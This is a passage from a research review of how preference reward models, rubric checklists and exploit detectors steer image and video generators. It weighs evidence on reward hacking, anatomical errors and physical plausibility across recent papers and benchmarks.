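The original generator lost by a much smaller margin than the one trained on ImageReward. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across these comparisons, people would choose the original over the ImageReward version about 94% of the time. They would choose it over the HPSv3 version about 57% of the time, though that preference could be due to chance.

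Training on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, produced images that people strongly disliked. Raters' blind spots can't easily explain this, because if ImageReward had merely learned to overlook the same faults as people do, people should have liked the images. ImageReward was also the most accurate of the existing scores on the 202 pairs, so a reward model that does well on existing images can still fail badly as a training target.

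The HPS run on Janus-Pro suggests the same. PickScore is also based on human votes, so it should have risen if the images were becoming more appealing to voters in general, but it showed no steady improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a reason for this kind of failure. The generator keeps changing during training while the reward model stays fixed, so the generator can start producing images that the reward model scores wrongly.

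In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score for how well an output matches its prompt. After 200 steps, that score had risen by 3.4% and two preference scores had barely changed. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%, most of which could have been avoided by stopping at step 200.

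Ba and colleagues argue that weak reward models are easier to exploit. By their measurements, CLIP predicts human preferences correctly 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer models, ICT and HP, reach about 88%. They may be right, but accuracy alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent exploitation. Training on ICT alone produced images that beat the original generator's on the HP score only 37% of the time. ICT and one of the two test datasets come from an earlier paper by the same team, which could inflate ICT's measured accuracy.

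Researchers can test whether a reward model misses something that people notice by showing both the same images. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, did this for prompt faithfulness. In one example, the prompt calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect one shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

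Six annotators judged 900 such pairs, and the majority chose the correct image in 82–91% of cases, depending on the subject. PickScore scored the correct image higher in only 31–34% of cases, HPS v2 in 25–38% and ImageReward in 48–62%. The two images in a pair had similar technical quality on average, so blur or noise probably doesn't explain the difference.

However, Roy and colleagues told annotators to judge only how well an image matched the prompt, while the reward models learned from votes about which image people preferred. Many people would rather look at a cat than a cockroach, and a reward model that predicts this is doing what it was built to do. A fairer comparison would also ask the annotators which image they liked more.

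CLIPScore did about as badly as PickScore and HPS v2, at 25–32%. CLIPScore was not trained on preference votes, and the other two are built on CLIP, so they may have inherited much of the problem from CLIP rather than picked it up from the votes.

Better labels can correct at least some of the problem. A small vision-language model tested by Roy and colleagues initially chose the correct image in 27–38% of cases. After training on about 12,000 pairs of the same kind, it did so in 91–98%. CLIP's predictions also became moderately accurate after Liang and colleagues trained it on plausibility scores. In both cases, the network could detect the relevant details when its labels depended on them.

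To separate flaws in the reward from changes to the generator, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, which raises a picture's reward score by adjusting only its starting noise. Raising the PickScore increased the share of images classified as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In a second test, where the prompts didn't mention race, a classifier labelled more than 80% of images of Black people as White after ReNO raised their HPS or ImageReward scores.

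These changes aren't structural errors, but they show that a reward can push images towards features unrelated to quality even when the generator learns nothing. Researchers could use the same method to test for structural errors, by raising a picture's score and having people count the malformed hands before and after.

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares two ways of rating the same images, which were generated from 30 prompts that tend to produce artifacts. When annotators gave each image a single realism score from 1 to 5, they often disagreed substantially. When they painted over the faulty regions instead, their answers were more consistent. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since annotators can all miss the same flaw, but the result shows that the form of the question affects the label.

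Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, tested more directly how the labels affect training. They made pairs of images that differ almost only in anatomy by taking generated images of people that annotators had checked for errors and damaging one part of each. They did this either by redrawing a region such as a hand or by altering the pose skeleton that guides the image. Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 pairs and kept 10,652.

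Li and colleagues then trained two generators, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, with DPO. They kept the prompts, number of pairs and training settings the same, and changed only the kind of pair. The table shows the share of images in which Gemini 3 Pro found an anatomical error. Its labels matched human labels 82% of the time.

| Training pairs | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 41.7% | 87.3% |
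| Two separate images, ranked as a whole | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring images from a larger set | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Real photographs and damaged copies | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Generated images and damaged copies | 29.3% | 77.5% |

Training on ordinary ranked pairs barely changed FLUX's error rate and reduced SDXL's by 5 points. Training on pairs with a wider gap in overall score reduced errors in both models. These results are good evidence against the strongest claim, that training on overall preferences makes anatomy worse. They fit the weaker claim that such training improves structure slowly because the images in each pair also differ in many other ways. In the VisionReward experiment described earlier, training SDXL on Pick-a-Pic votes left its fidelity score unchanged.

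DPO doesn't use a reward model during training, and the optimization method was the same in every row, so the differences must come from the pairs. These differences don't show whether the people who made the ordinary rankings missed anatomical errors or noticed them but gave more weight to something else. Researchers could find out by having people inspect the ordinary pairs for anatomical errors and counting how often the anatomically sounder image had lost.

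At first, better anatomy came with a lower preference score. Training FLUX on the damaged copies with standard DPO reduced its HPSv3 score from 10.31 to 9.68. HPSv3 was probably not just penalising correct hands, because Li and colleagues also saw a loss of overall visual quality.

Standard DPO always rewards a wider gap between the winner and the loser, so Li and colleagues replaced it with a version with a small, fixed target gap and extra weight on the damaged region. The error rate stayed low, at 28.9%, and the HPSv3 score recovered to 10.36, slightly above the original generator's. When they set the target gap much higher, the HPSv3 score fell substantially and anatomy hardly improved.

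## Does adding checklists to the preference reward solve the problem?

In the Arena-T2I Hard experiments, adding a checklist to PickScore made both generators more faithful to their prompts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) develops this combination into a full training recipe and tests it with live public votes. The team comes from UCLA and Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the voting site. Their recipe clearly raises the share of votes a generator wins, but it has no reward for drawing hands or guitars correctly.

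### A recipe with four signals

The recipe judges each picture in four ways:

- **Preference reward.** A vision-language model gives the picture a score. The team trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 5 million votes, which visitors to the site cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.
- **Faithfulness checklist.** A VLM judge answers yes/no questions about what the prompt asks for, about 18 per prompt, using the dependency rules from Arena-T2I Hard.
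- **Constraint checklist.** The same judge checks that the picture contains nothing the user wanted left out. One standard question is whether it is free of prominent objects and decoration that the prompt didn't request.
- **Exploit detectors.** These look for known tricks that raise the preference score without improving the picture.

The constraint checklist counts only for strict prompts, which leave little room for additions, such as a request for a pixel-art trading spaceship seen from above with no background. For an open prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", adding scenery is a reasonable creative choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified about 31% of the 10,000 training prompts as strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts, and their labels matched Gemini's 89.5% of the time. However, they disagreed with Gemini on 20 of the 120 prompts it called strict, so the recipe probably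 discourages some additions that users would have welcomed.

To design the detectors, the team first trained a generator on the other three signals and examined 205 of its failures. They found two recurring problems. Some pictures contained garbled lettering that nobody had asked for. Others looked like photographs even though the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The lettering detector checks one picture at a time. The photorealism detector compares the picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, because it is hard to judge from a single picture whether it is too photographic.

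### How the veto works

The recipe converts the preference, faithfulness and constraint scores to standard deviations, as GDPO does, and adds them with equal weights. The detectors don't add a fourth term to this sum. Instead, they can cancel a positive preference reward:

safeguarded preference reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the converted preference reward, and v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise.

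| Preference reward (z) | No exploit found (v = 0) | Exploit found (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |

A picture gets no bonus for passing the detectors, so the generator can't build up reward just by satisfying them. Ban and colleagues compared this veto with a version that adds a reward for passing the detectors to the total. The veto version won 63.5% of comparisons with the original generator, while the additive version won 52.6%.

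The conversion to standard deviations may explain part of this difference. Suppose 5% of pictures fail a detector, and the additive version converts the pass/fail results like the other scores. A pass would then be worth +0.23 and a failure −4.36, so a single garbled word could outweigh all of a picture's other scores.

The veto is mild by comparison, which could be a weakness for structural errors. Suppose a developer added a detector for slack guitar strings, and the glossy picture had a preference reward of +1.2 and the plain one −0.5. The veto would cut the glossy picture's reward to 0, still 0.5 ahead of the plain one. A picture of a playable guitar would need an above-average preference score to get a higher reward than the glossy picture. One of the 24 pictures the recipe generates per prompt might have such a score, but the veto doesn't guarantee that sound pictures get higher rewards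 than broken ones.

### What each part contributes

The team trained FLUX.2 [dev], an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on different combinations of these signals. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 then compared each trained version with the original on 1,000 prompts from the voting site. A win rate of 0.5 means the trained version and the original were equally good.

| Training reward | Win rate (Gemini) | Win rate (GPT-5.4) |
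|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference + faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Same + constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| Same + constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| Same + detectors | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Full recipe (average of the last two generators) | 0.660 | 0.572 |

Neither the preference reward nor the faithfulness checklist was enough by itself. With the preference reward alone, the generator was level with the original with Gemini as the judge and worse with GPT-5.4. Its images increasingly lost to the original's on faithfulness, while their overall visual quality held up. This is good evidence that training on a preference score can trade faithfulness for looks, even when the score comes from millions of votes. With the checklist alone, the images became less detailed and lost nearly two-thirds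 of comparisons.

Combining the two produced the largest improvement. The constraint checklist added another 5 points when Gemini was the judge, but almost nothing when GPT-5.4 was. The detectors hardly changed the win rate, which fell slightly with Gemini as the judge and rose slightly with GPT-5.4, but a larger share of the generator's wins came from clean lettering (9%, up from 3%) and faithfulness (16%, up from 9%). The full recipe averages the weights of the generators trained with and without detectors, which had different strengths.

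These figures are probably somewhat too high, because for each reward the team saved five versions during training and reported the one that did best on these same prompts. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the full recipe's win rate was 0.601, compared with 0.527 for preference alone. The team also trained only one generator per combination, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

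The choice of rewards matters more than their number. An existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore, and adds object-detection and lettering rewards in some stages, had a win rate of only 0.290. All three main scores are based on CLIP, so they may share many weaknesses.

The strongest evidence for the full recipe comes from the live voting site, where people vote without knowing which generator made which image. The recipe raised FLUX.2 from 1,133 to 1,202 Elo points, which means the trained version would win about 60% of votes against the original. The two ratings have margins of error of 14 and 13 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But Arena Intelligence trained its reward model on votes from the same site, so we would expect the recipe to do best with those voters.

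### A second generator gained less

Ban and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Ideogram 4, the highest-ranked open generator on the site. Training damaged its lettering, so they added a reward for correct text to every run. Even with this reward, the model trained on preference had a win rate of 0.266 against the original. Adding the faithfulness checklist raised this to 0.401, and adding constraints on strict prompts raised it to 0.553.

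GPT-5.4 gave the preference-only version a similarly low 0.285, so both judges rated Ideogram 4 much worse after preference-only training. They disagreed about the version trained on both preference and faithfulness, which GPT-5.4 scored at 0.579. On the voting site, the best version gained about 20 Elo points, which corresponds to roughly 53% of votes against the original.

An imperfect reward may do more harm to a strong generator, as it did to the larger version of Janus-Pro when Hong and colleagues trained that model on HPS. But Ideogram 4 also differs from FLUX.2 in size, design and training settings, so we can't conclude from this comparison that its higher starting quality was the cause.

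### More votes help, but with diminishing returns

To measure the value of more votes, the team saved the preference model at several points in its training and used each version in the recipe with strict-prompt constraints but no detectors.

| Vote pairs seen by the preference model | Win rate (Gemini) |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

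Two-thirds of the gain came from the first tenfold increase in votes. The next 56-fold increase added 3.5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With 10,000 votes, the recipe with checklists did slightly better than preference training with all the votes (0.537 compared with 0.507), although that difference could be due to chance. A developer with a modest set of votes may therefore gain more from adding checklists than from collecting millions more votes.

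More votes can make the preference model better at predicting what voters choose, including for rare subjects and styles, but they don't help with defects that most voters miss. The experiment doesn't test this limit, because it also measures success by choices between whole images.

### Checklists can be gamed too

One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. The generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A checklist might ask whether there are toys in the picture, and a judge can recognise a solid horse more easily than one formed by steam. Ban and colleagues suggest that the faithfulness reward encourages such extra objects because they make the requested things easier to recognise. They don't report how often this happens, but Gemini's higher scores for the version with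 constraints are consistent with their explanation.

The constraint checklist has the opposite weakness. A generator can satisfy it by leaving things out, since a blank background contains no unwanted objects. When the team applied constraints to every prompt, one picture lost its harmless background details, leaving only flat white behind the subject. Using the constraints only on strict prompts reduces this problem, but it could still arise when a strict prompt mentions only part of what a good picture should contain.

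Preference rewards can also lead to extra objects. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), one prompt describes a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the picture still got a high score. The wooden horse may have helped the judge recognise a toy, whereas the person may have made the picture more attractive. Combining the two rewards makes sense because they have different weaknesses, but both can favour a cluttered picture.

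A judge's mistakes also become part of the reward. In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generators on ten yes/no criteria for each prompt. Their judge, o4-mini, agreed with people 94.8% of the time, but it miscounted tangled bicycles, overlapping zebras and extra poles beside traffic lights. These mistakes were most common when the generator was weak. Training raised a stronger generator's counting score on one benchmark from 0.456 to 0.613, but a weaker generator's score barely changed, going from 0.250 to 0.247. This is a concern for structural errors, because malformed objects seem to make the judge less reliable.

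Written criticism gives a generator more information than a score, but it can also pass on the critic's taste. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* describes a case where the prompt asks for four brown monkeys and the generator draws three. A VLM rewrites the prompt to correct the number, but also adds a mossy log and golden sunset light. Training the generator to imitate its own output for such rewritten prompts teaches it the added scenery as well as the correction. When the researchers told the VLM to favour sunsets, the share of one generator's images that showed sunsets rose from 2.2% to more than 80%.

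Their solution is to write the new description twice, once with "four" and once with "three", and train only on the difference between the generator's two predictions. The log and the sunset appear in both descriptions, so they largely cancel out. Sunsets stayed below 4% of images, and the generator still followed prompts better. A similar pair of descriptions might train a generator to draw taut strings instead of slack ones without changing the rest of the picture, but the critic would first have to detect the slack strings.

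### Would the recipe notice a broken guitar?

Like other checklists based on prompts, the faithfulness questions would rarely cover fingers or strings. The constraint questions are about prominent unwanted objects, backgrounds and styles, so they don't cover a sixth finger. The two detectors detect garbled text and drift towards photorealism, and neither checks anatomy or physics. The recipe therefore relies on the preference reward to penalise most structural errors.

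Some evidence suggests that structural errors were not the generator's main problem. The researchers inspected 205 failures and reported only garbled text and excessive photorealism as recurring exploits. If training had produced many more malformed hands, they would probably have noticed. However, they were looking for habits introduced by training, so they might have missed faults that the original generator already had. Counting malformed hands and objects in images from the original and trained versions could settle this.

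We can't tell from the win rates whether adding checklists solves the problem. Gemini and GPT-5.4 chose the better picture overall, and distortion was only one part of one criterion in their instructions. The public votes were also overall preferences. If voters often miss slack strings, a generator could rise on the leaderboard while drawing as many as before.

### Learning the questions from votes

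The checklists in this recipe come from prompts, so they don't show which qualities matter most to people. Kao and colleagues, whose team includes researchers who also worked on the Arena recipe, instead learn a small set of general rules from 256 preference votes:

1. A VLM looks at both images in a pair, explains why people preferred the winner, and turns the explanation into rules that could apply to other images.
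2. A judge estimates the probability that each image satisfies each rule.
3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the votes. It includes a penalty that drops redundant rules, and the method keeps only rules with positive weights.
4. The method finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, writes new rules to explain them, and repeats the process.

The reward is the weighted sum of the probabilities:

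R = Σ wⱼ · P(image satisfies rule j)

This is similar to VisionReward, except that the rules come from votes instead of a list written by researchers. On votes from a separate benchmark, a small judge with these rules predicted people's choices 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the small judge 63.9%. The rules helped a stronger judge, Gemini 3 Flash, very little: it scored 70.8% when it compared images without them, and 70.8% or 71.4% with them, depending on which votes the rules came from.

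The rules also worked better than HPSv3 as a training reward. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward and measured how well it followed the short prompts in UniGenBench++. HPSv3 lowered the score from 61.0 to 58.8, while rules learned from 256 of the HPSv3 votes raised it to 62.7. So votes can contain useful information that a conventional reward model doesn't capture well, though some of the improvement may come from the judge's own knowledge of what prompts mean.

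But rules learned from votes will miss what the voters overlook. If few raters notice slack strings, a regression on their votes would give a rule about strings a low weight or drop it. This is easier to correct than in an ordinary reward model, because a developer can see the low weight and raise it.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) is even more likely to discard such a rule. For each labelled pair, a VLM writes criteria that explain the vote, and the method then checks whether a judge using them would choose the same winner. If not, it revises the criteria and eventually discards them. If raters chose the glossy guitar, a criterion that says strings must be taut would favour the picture they rejected and fail the check. The method could keep that criterion only if it came from a pair that the playable guitar won.

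The criteria do make judges more consistent. Without them, a VLM's choice often depended on which image came first. Criteria based on human votes reduced the measured gap between the two orders from 30–35 points to about 9–10. Training FLUX.1-dev on the resulting choices raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80. The higher score shows that the model handles objects, counts and colours better, but it is little evidence of better anatomy.

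Feng and colleagues avoid the voters' blind spots by having a language model write the criteria from each prompt instead of from votes. The criteria can include realism as well as counts and colours. Their method raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.812 to 0.897, while training on HPS v2 lowered it to 0.802. The two studies use different setups, which may be why their starting scores differ. *RULER* (2026) applies the same idea to vector drawings, with six weighted criteria for each prompt. A realism criterion could catch a malformed hand, but if it is worded generally, the judge has to find the fault without help.

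### Rewarding structure directly

Some developers now train specific rewards for structural errors. *WeLM-Image*, Tencent's 2026 report on a generator, describes a checklist for prompt faithfulness alongside rewards for aesthetics, lettering and natural appearance. The aesthetic reward includes a detector for deformed structures. Tencent's researchers found that general-purpose VLMs are still fairly weak at recognising such deformities, but can often locate and explain a fault when told which broad type of deformity an image contains. The researchers used these explanations to train the detector, so they needed only a modest number of human labels. They give aesthetics and deformities more weight for portrait prompts.

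Tencent's earlier *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) also describes using DPO to reduce structural distortions, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for aesthetics and fewer distortions. *InfinityHuman* (2025) has a narrower reward for videos of people speaking. The researchers built a dataset of 10,000 paired hand images and used it to train a model that scores how realistic hands look. During training, this model scores a randomly chosen frame, and the generator learns to raise the score. Because the score is based on a single frame, it can reflect errors such as a sixth finger but not impossible movements.

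A structural reward also has to count for enough. If a developer simply adds it to the preference reward, a beautiful picture can still make up for a deformed hand. WeLM-Image's reward for image editing has a stricter rule that could help:

reward = P × (0.4 + 0.4C + 0.2Q)

P measures whether the edit follows the instruction, C whether the rest of the picture stays the same, and Q visual quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An edit with P = 0.5 and C = Q = 1 gets 0.5, while an edit with P = 1 and C = Q = 0.5 gets 0.7. If P measured structural correctness instead, an image of a broken guitar could not win on visual quality alone, as long as the detector gave it a low enough P.

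Ba and colleagues train on several rewards without giving them fixed weights. They generate several pictures for each prompt and find those on the Pareto frontier. A picture is on the frontier if no other picture is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Training moves the other pictures' scores towards the frontier. If one of the rewards measured structure accurately, a plain picture of a playable guitar could stay on the frontier, because a glossier picture with worse structure would lose to it on that reward. Improving every reward at once is difficult, though. With two rewards, 48% of pictures beat the baseline on both, but with four, only 17% beat it on all.

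A generator can game a structural detector, as it can any other reward. *MagicMirror* (2025), which trains a model to find faults in generated images, warns that such a model could learn to label every picture with hands as faulty. A generator trained on that detector could then earn a high reward by hiding hands in pockets or behind a guitar. To keep the detector from learning this shortcut, *MagicMirror* adjusts the mix of training examples to include enough correct hands. A developer could also compare how often hands appear in the generator's output before and after training.

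For some requirements, a program can replace the judge. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) uses programs to check exact constraints in the pixels of generated images, without a learned model that could misjudge them. The training scenes are synthetic, but the benefits carry over to ordinary prompts. This works when someone can state a requirement precisely enough to program it. It would be much harder to program a check for whether a hand in a photograph could play the chord it is holding.

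## Do viewers' preferences track physical correctness in video?

A program can check movement more easily than it can check whether a hand could play a chord. If a generated video shows a ball rolling off a table, researchers can compare it with footage of a real ball, or check the motion against a known law such as conservation of momentum. Neither test depends on opinion, so researchers can compare the results with how good the video looks to viewers. This independence is especially useful because the eye-tracking experiments suggest that viewers mostly follow the main movement, and they may overlook an impossible event beside it.

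### Comparing generated videos with real ones

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) built the Physics-IQ benchmark from 66 small experiments, such as toppling a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each experiment from three angles, then repeated it to see how much the outcome varies naturally. A video generator receives either the first three seconds of a recording or a single frame, usually with a text description, and produces the next five seconds.

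To score the result, a program marks the pixels where something moves. One measure, spatial IoU (intersection over union), captures whether movement happens in the right place:

spatial IoU = pixels with movement in both videos / pixels with movement in either video

Suppose the real ball crosses 100 pixels and the generated ball crosses 80, with 60 pixels in common. Then 120 pixels have movement in at least one video, and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Pairs of real takes of the same experiment averaged only 0.678, so the overall score is scaled to give a second real take 100. Three other measures cover when movement happens, how much there is, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between the videos.

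Motamed and colleagues measured realism separately. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each experiment and asked which was generated. If the generated videos looked perfectly real, Gemini would be right 50% of the time. The table shows four of the eight video generators.

| Model | Physics-IQ score | Gemini picked out the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (given several frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
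| Lumiere (given several frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Of the eight models, Sora made the most realistic videos and had the lowest physics score. The correlation between realism and physics across the models was −0.46, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.4. This is reasonable evidence against a strong positive link, but not enough to show that making videos more realistic makes their physics worse.

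Another explanation for Sora's low score is that it often cut to a different shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the scoring treats a cut as a large amount of wrong movement. The realism scores have a weakness too, because they come from an AI model whose explanations often had little to do with the video.

One failure illustrates the problem better than the correlation does. In a real experiment, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water and the flame goes out. In Runway's version, each frame looks realistic, but the sequence is impossible because a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

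### A corrected benchmark and newer models

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test videos in the Physics-IQ benchmark and found that 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One test shows a rubber duck sitting still on a table. With the original prompt, the video generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that interacted with the duck. The new prompt specifies that the scene contains only what the text describes.

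Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed irrelevant movement from the reference footage and scored each video separately. These changes considerably altered the ranking of six newer generators (the old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.46). Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts. Its score on the original scale doubled from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. In an earlier run, from October 2025, it had scored 42.8 with the original prompts. A low score can therefore result from camera movement or a change in the service, as well as from bad physics.

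Scores have risen during 2026. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 for its own generator, the highest of 17 models in a September comparison. In *PhysLoop*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report higher scores for Seedance 2.5 and for a system that combines it with a physics simulator. In this system, a language model builds the scene in the simulator, and a video generator then makes the simulation look realistic.

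| System | Physics-IQ Verified score | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (June) | 34.8 | One frame and text |
| StrucPhysVideo (September) | 45.5 | One frame and text |
| Seedance 2.5 | 48.1 | A three-second clip |
| Claude Opus 5 + simulator + Seedance 2.5 | 53.8 | One frame and a scene description |

The systems received different inputs, so small differences in their scores mean little. Even the best system scores far below the 100 that a second real take would get.

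The benchmark compares each video with one filmed result, so a video can also lose points for showing a different outcome that is equally possible, such as a glass shattering in another way. When PhysLoop used GPT-6 Astra instead of Claude Opus 5, the score fell slightly, to 52.1, but people judged that the system completed more of a separate set of tasks (85% compared with 71%).

### Do generators find possible motion more likely?

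*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing the generator without asking it to make a video. It uses pairs of videos made with 3D software, with the same objects, camera and lighting. One video in each pair obeys physics, and the other breaks one rule. For example, a ball gains energy when it bounces.

The test adds random noise to both videos and has the generator predict the noise. Generators learn to do this during training, and a smaller prediction error means, roughly, that the generator treats the video as more likely. If the error for the possible video is at least as large as the error for the impossible one, the generator fails on that pair:

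plausibility preference error = failed pairs / all pairs

If a scene has three physically possible versions and four impossible ones, there are 12 ways to pair a possible version with an impossible one. A generator that fails on five of these pairs has an error of 42%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yuan and colleagues averaged this error over ten variations of each of 12 scenarios, which cover solid objects, cloth, fluids and shadows.

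The 12 generators had average errors between 43.6% and 60.8%, so even the best was only slightly better than guessing. Larger models generally did better. Some results were far worse than chance. Mochi, for example, favoured the impossible video in 84% of pairs showing an impact on a pyramid. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion may sometimes be visually simpler, which would make the noise easier to predict.

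They then compared this measure with automatic scores for visual quality. Generators with better physics did not tend to score higher on aesthetic quality (the correlation was −0.05). If this was calculated across the 12 generators, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. This suggests that an aesthetic score is a poor substitute for a physics test, but it doesn't show what viewers prefer, because a program produced the aesthetic scores.

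The physics measure partly matches human judgments. Human raters scored 120 videos from each generator for physical correctness, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the LikePhys ranking, so the two rankings placed the same generator higher in about 72% of pairs.

### Asking about physics and appearance separately

*VideoPhy-2* (2025) is a benchmark in which people rate a video's physical commonsense from 1 to 5, such as whether a football starts to move when someone kicks it. They rate how well the video matches its prompt separately, and a video passes overall only if it gets at least 4 on both scales. Raters also mark which listed rules the video follows or breaks, such as "the ball should go down", and add violations that the list doesn't cover.

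*Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) reports recent scores on 360 of the benchmark's prompts. The table shows the share of videos that reached a score of 4, apparently from an automatic rater.

| Generator | Physics, standard prompts | Physics, hard prompts | Physics and prompt match, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 75% | 61% | 20% |
| Turbo Wan2.2 14B | 68% | 48% | 23% |
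| Wan2.2 5B | 58% | 44% | 19% |

Proprio is a way to get more plausible videos from an existing generator without retraining it. Like LikePhys, it uses the generator's own prediction errors, either to choose among several videos or to adjust the starting noise. To test it, Hassan and colleagues collected 330 responses to pairs of videos, asking about physical plausibility and visual quality separately.

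People chose Proprio's video as more plausible in about two-thirds of comparisons, but as better looking in only about half. The remaining votes were split between the other video and no preference. When both videos started from the same image, most people had no preference about visual quality, yet 68% still found Proprio's video more plausible. A developer who had asked only about visual quality would have missed most of this improvement. The study was small and used volunteers, but it is direct evidence that the wording of the question affects what a vote measures. The study doesn't show how the same people would have voted if asked which video they preferred overall.

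For PhysLoop, Chen and colleagues asked raters to score videos from nine systems on physical plausibility, visual realism and whether causes led to the right effects. They instructed raters that "attractive appearance should not raise the physical-plausibility score". Raters also compared pairs of videos and chose the better one overall. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Physics (out of 5) | Realism (out of 5) | Comparisons won |
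|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni | 3.11 | 3.82 | 19% |
| MiniMax H3 | 3.63 | 4.27 | 45% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 54% |
| PhysLoop, simulation only | 3.94 | 2.59 | 34% |
| PhysLoop with Seedance 2.5 | 4.06 | 3.72 | 76% |

Raters seem to have at least partly separated visual realism from physical correctness. The bare simulations looked the least realistic of all nine systems but had the second-highest physics score. A strong halo effect, like the one in the study of attractive faces, would have lowered their physics score.

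The overall preferences suggest that viewers care about more than looks. The full PhysLoop system won most often, although its videos looked less realistic than those from Seedance alone. But good physics did not make up for a very artificial appearance, since the bare simulations lost about two-thirds of their comparisons.

Across all nine systems, the share of comparisons won has a correlation of 0.75 with the physics ratings and 0.22 with the realism ratings. This difference depends on Gemini Omni, which had the lowest physics score and won least often. Without it, both correlations are about 0.45. So these viewers valued both, and nine systems are too few to tell which mattered more.

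These viewers also had more guidance than people who cast ordinary votes. Their instructions were to consider physics, realism, cause and effect, and whether the video showed the requested event. Someone who glances at two videos in an app might put more weight on realism.

### Smooth motion is partial evidence of good physics

Visual quality and physical correctness partly overlap. An object that flickers or jumps from one place to another looks bad and also breaks the laws of physics. Voters who reject such videos are penalising a structural error, even if they think of it as poor image quality.

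Yuan and colleagues found some sign of this overlap. Generators with better physics on LikePhys tended to produce slightly smoother motion (a correlation of 0.15) and less flicker (0.12). Both correlations are weak, although Yuan and colleagues call them moderate, and they could be due to chance if they were calculated from only 12 generators.

Smoothness rules out only some physical errors, since a ball that drifts gently upwards still moves smoothly. Correct motion can also be abrupt, as when a glass shatters. In Hassan and colleagues' tests, Turbo Wan2.2 scored 0.99 out of 1 for motion smoothness on VideoPhy-2 prompts, but fewer than half of its videos for the hard prompts had a good physics rating. Because smoothness was already near the maximum, rewarding it further could hardly improve the physics. Proprio raised the physics ratings while smoothness stayed at 0.98 or 0.99.

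### Automatic physics scores can reward appearance

*VideoPhy* (2024), the predecessor of VideoPhy-2, introduced an automatic rater, a video-language model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on human judgments of prompt match and physical commonsense.

The PhysLoop results raise doubts about this rater. The rater gave Seedance alone a physics score of 21.5 and the full PhysLoop system 15.3, although people rated the full system's physics higher. Across the nine systems, the rater's physics scores correlate at 0.91 with people's *realism* ratings and at −0.35 with their physics ratings. A developer who trained a generator on this score could reward realism while believing that the generator was learning physics.

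This may be partly because six of the nine systems start from a simulation, so their videos look unlike the ones the rater learned from. Chen and colleagues also suggest that automatic raters favour the visual style of ordinary video generators. The rater did better on the ordinary generators in the LikePhys study, where its ranking correlated with people's physics ratings at 0.39, compared with −0.09 for the newer VideoPhy-2 rater.

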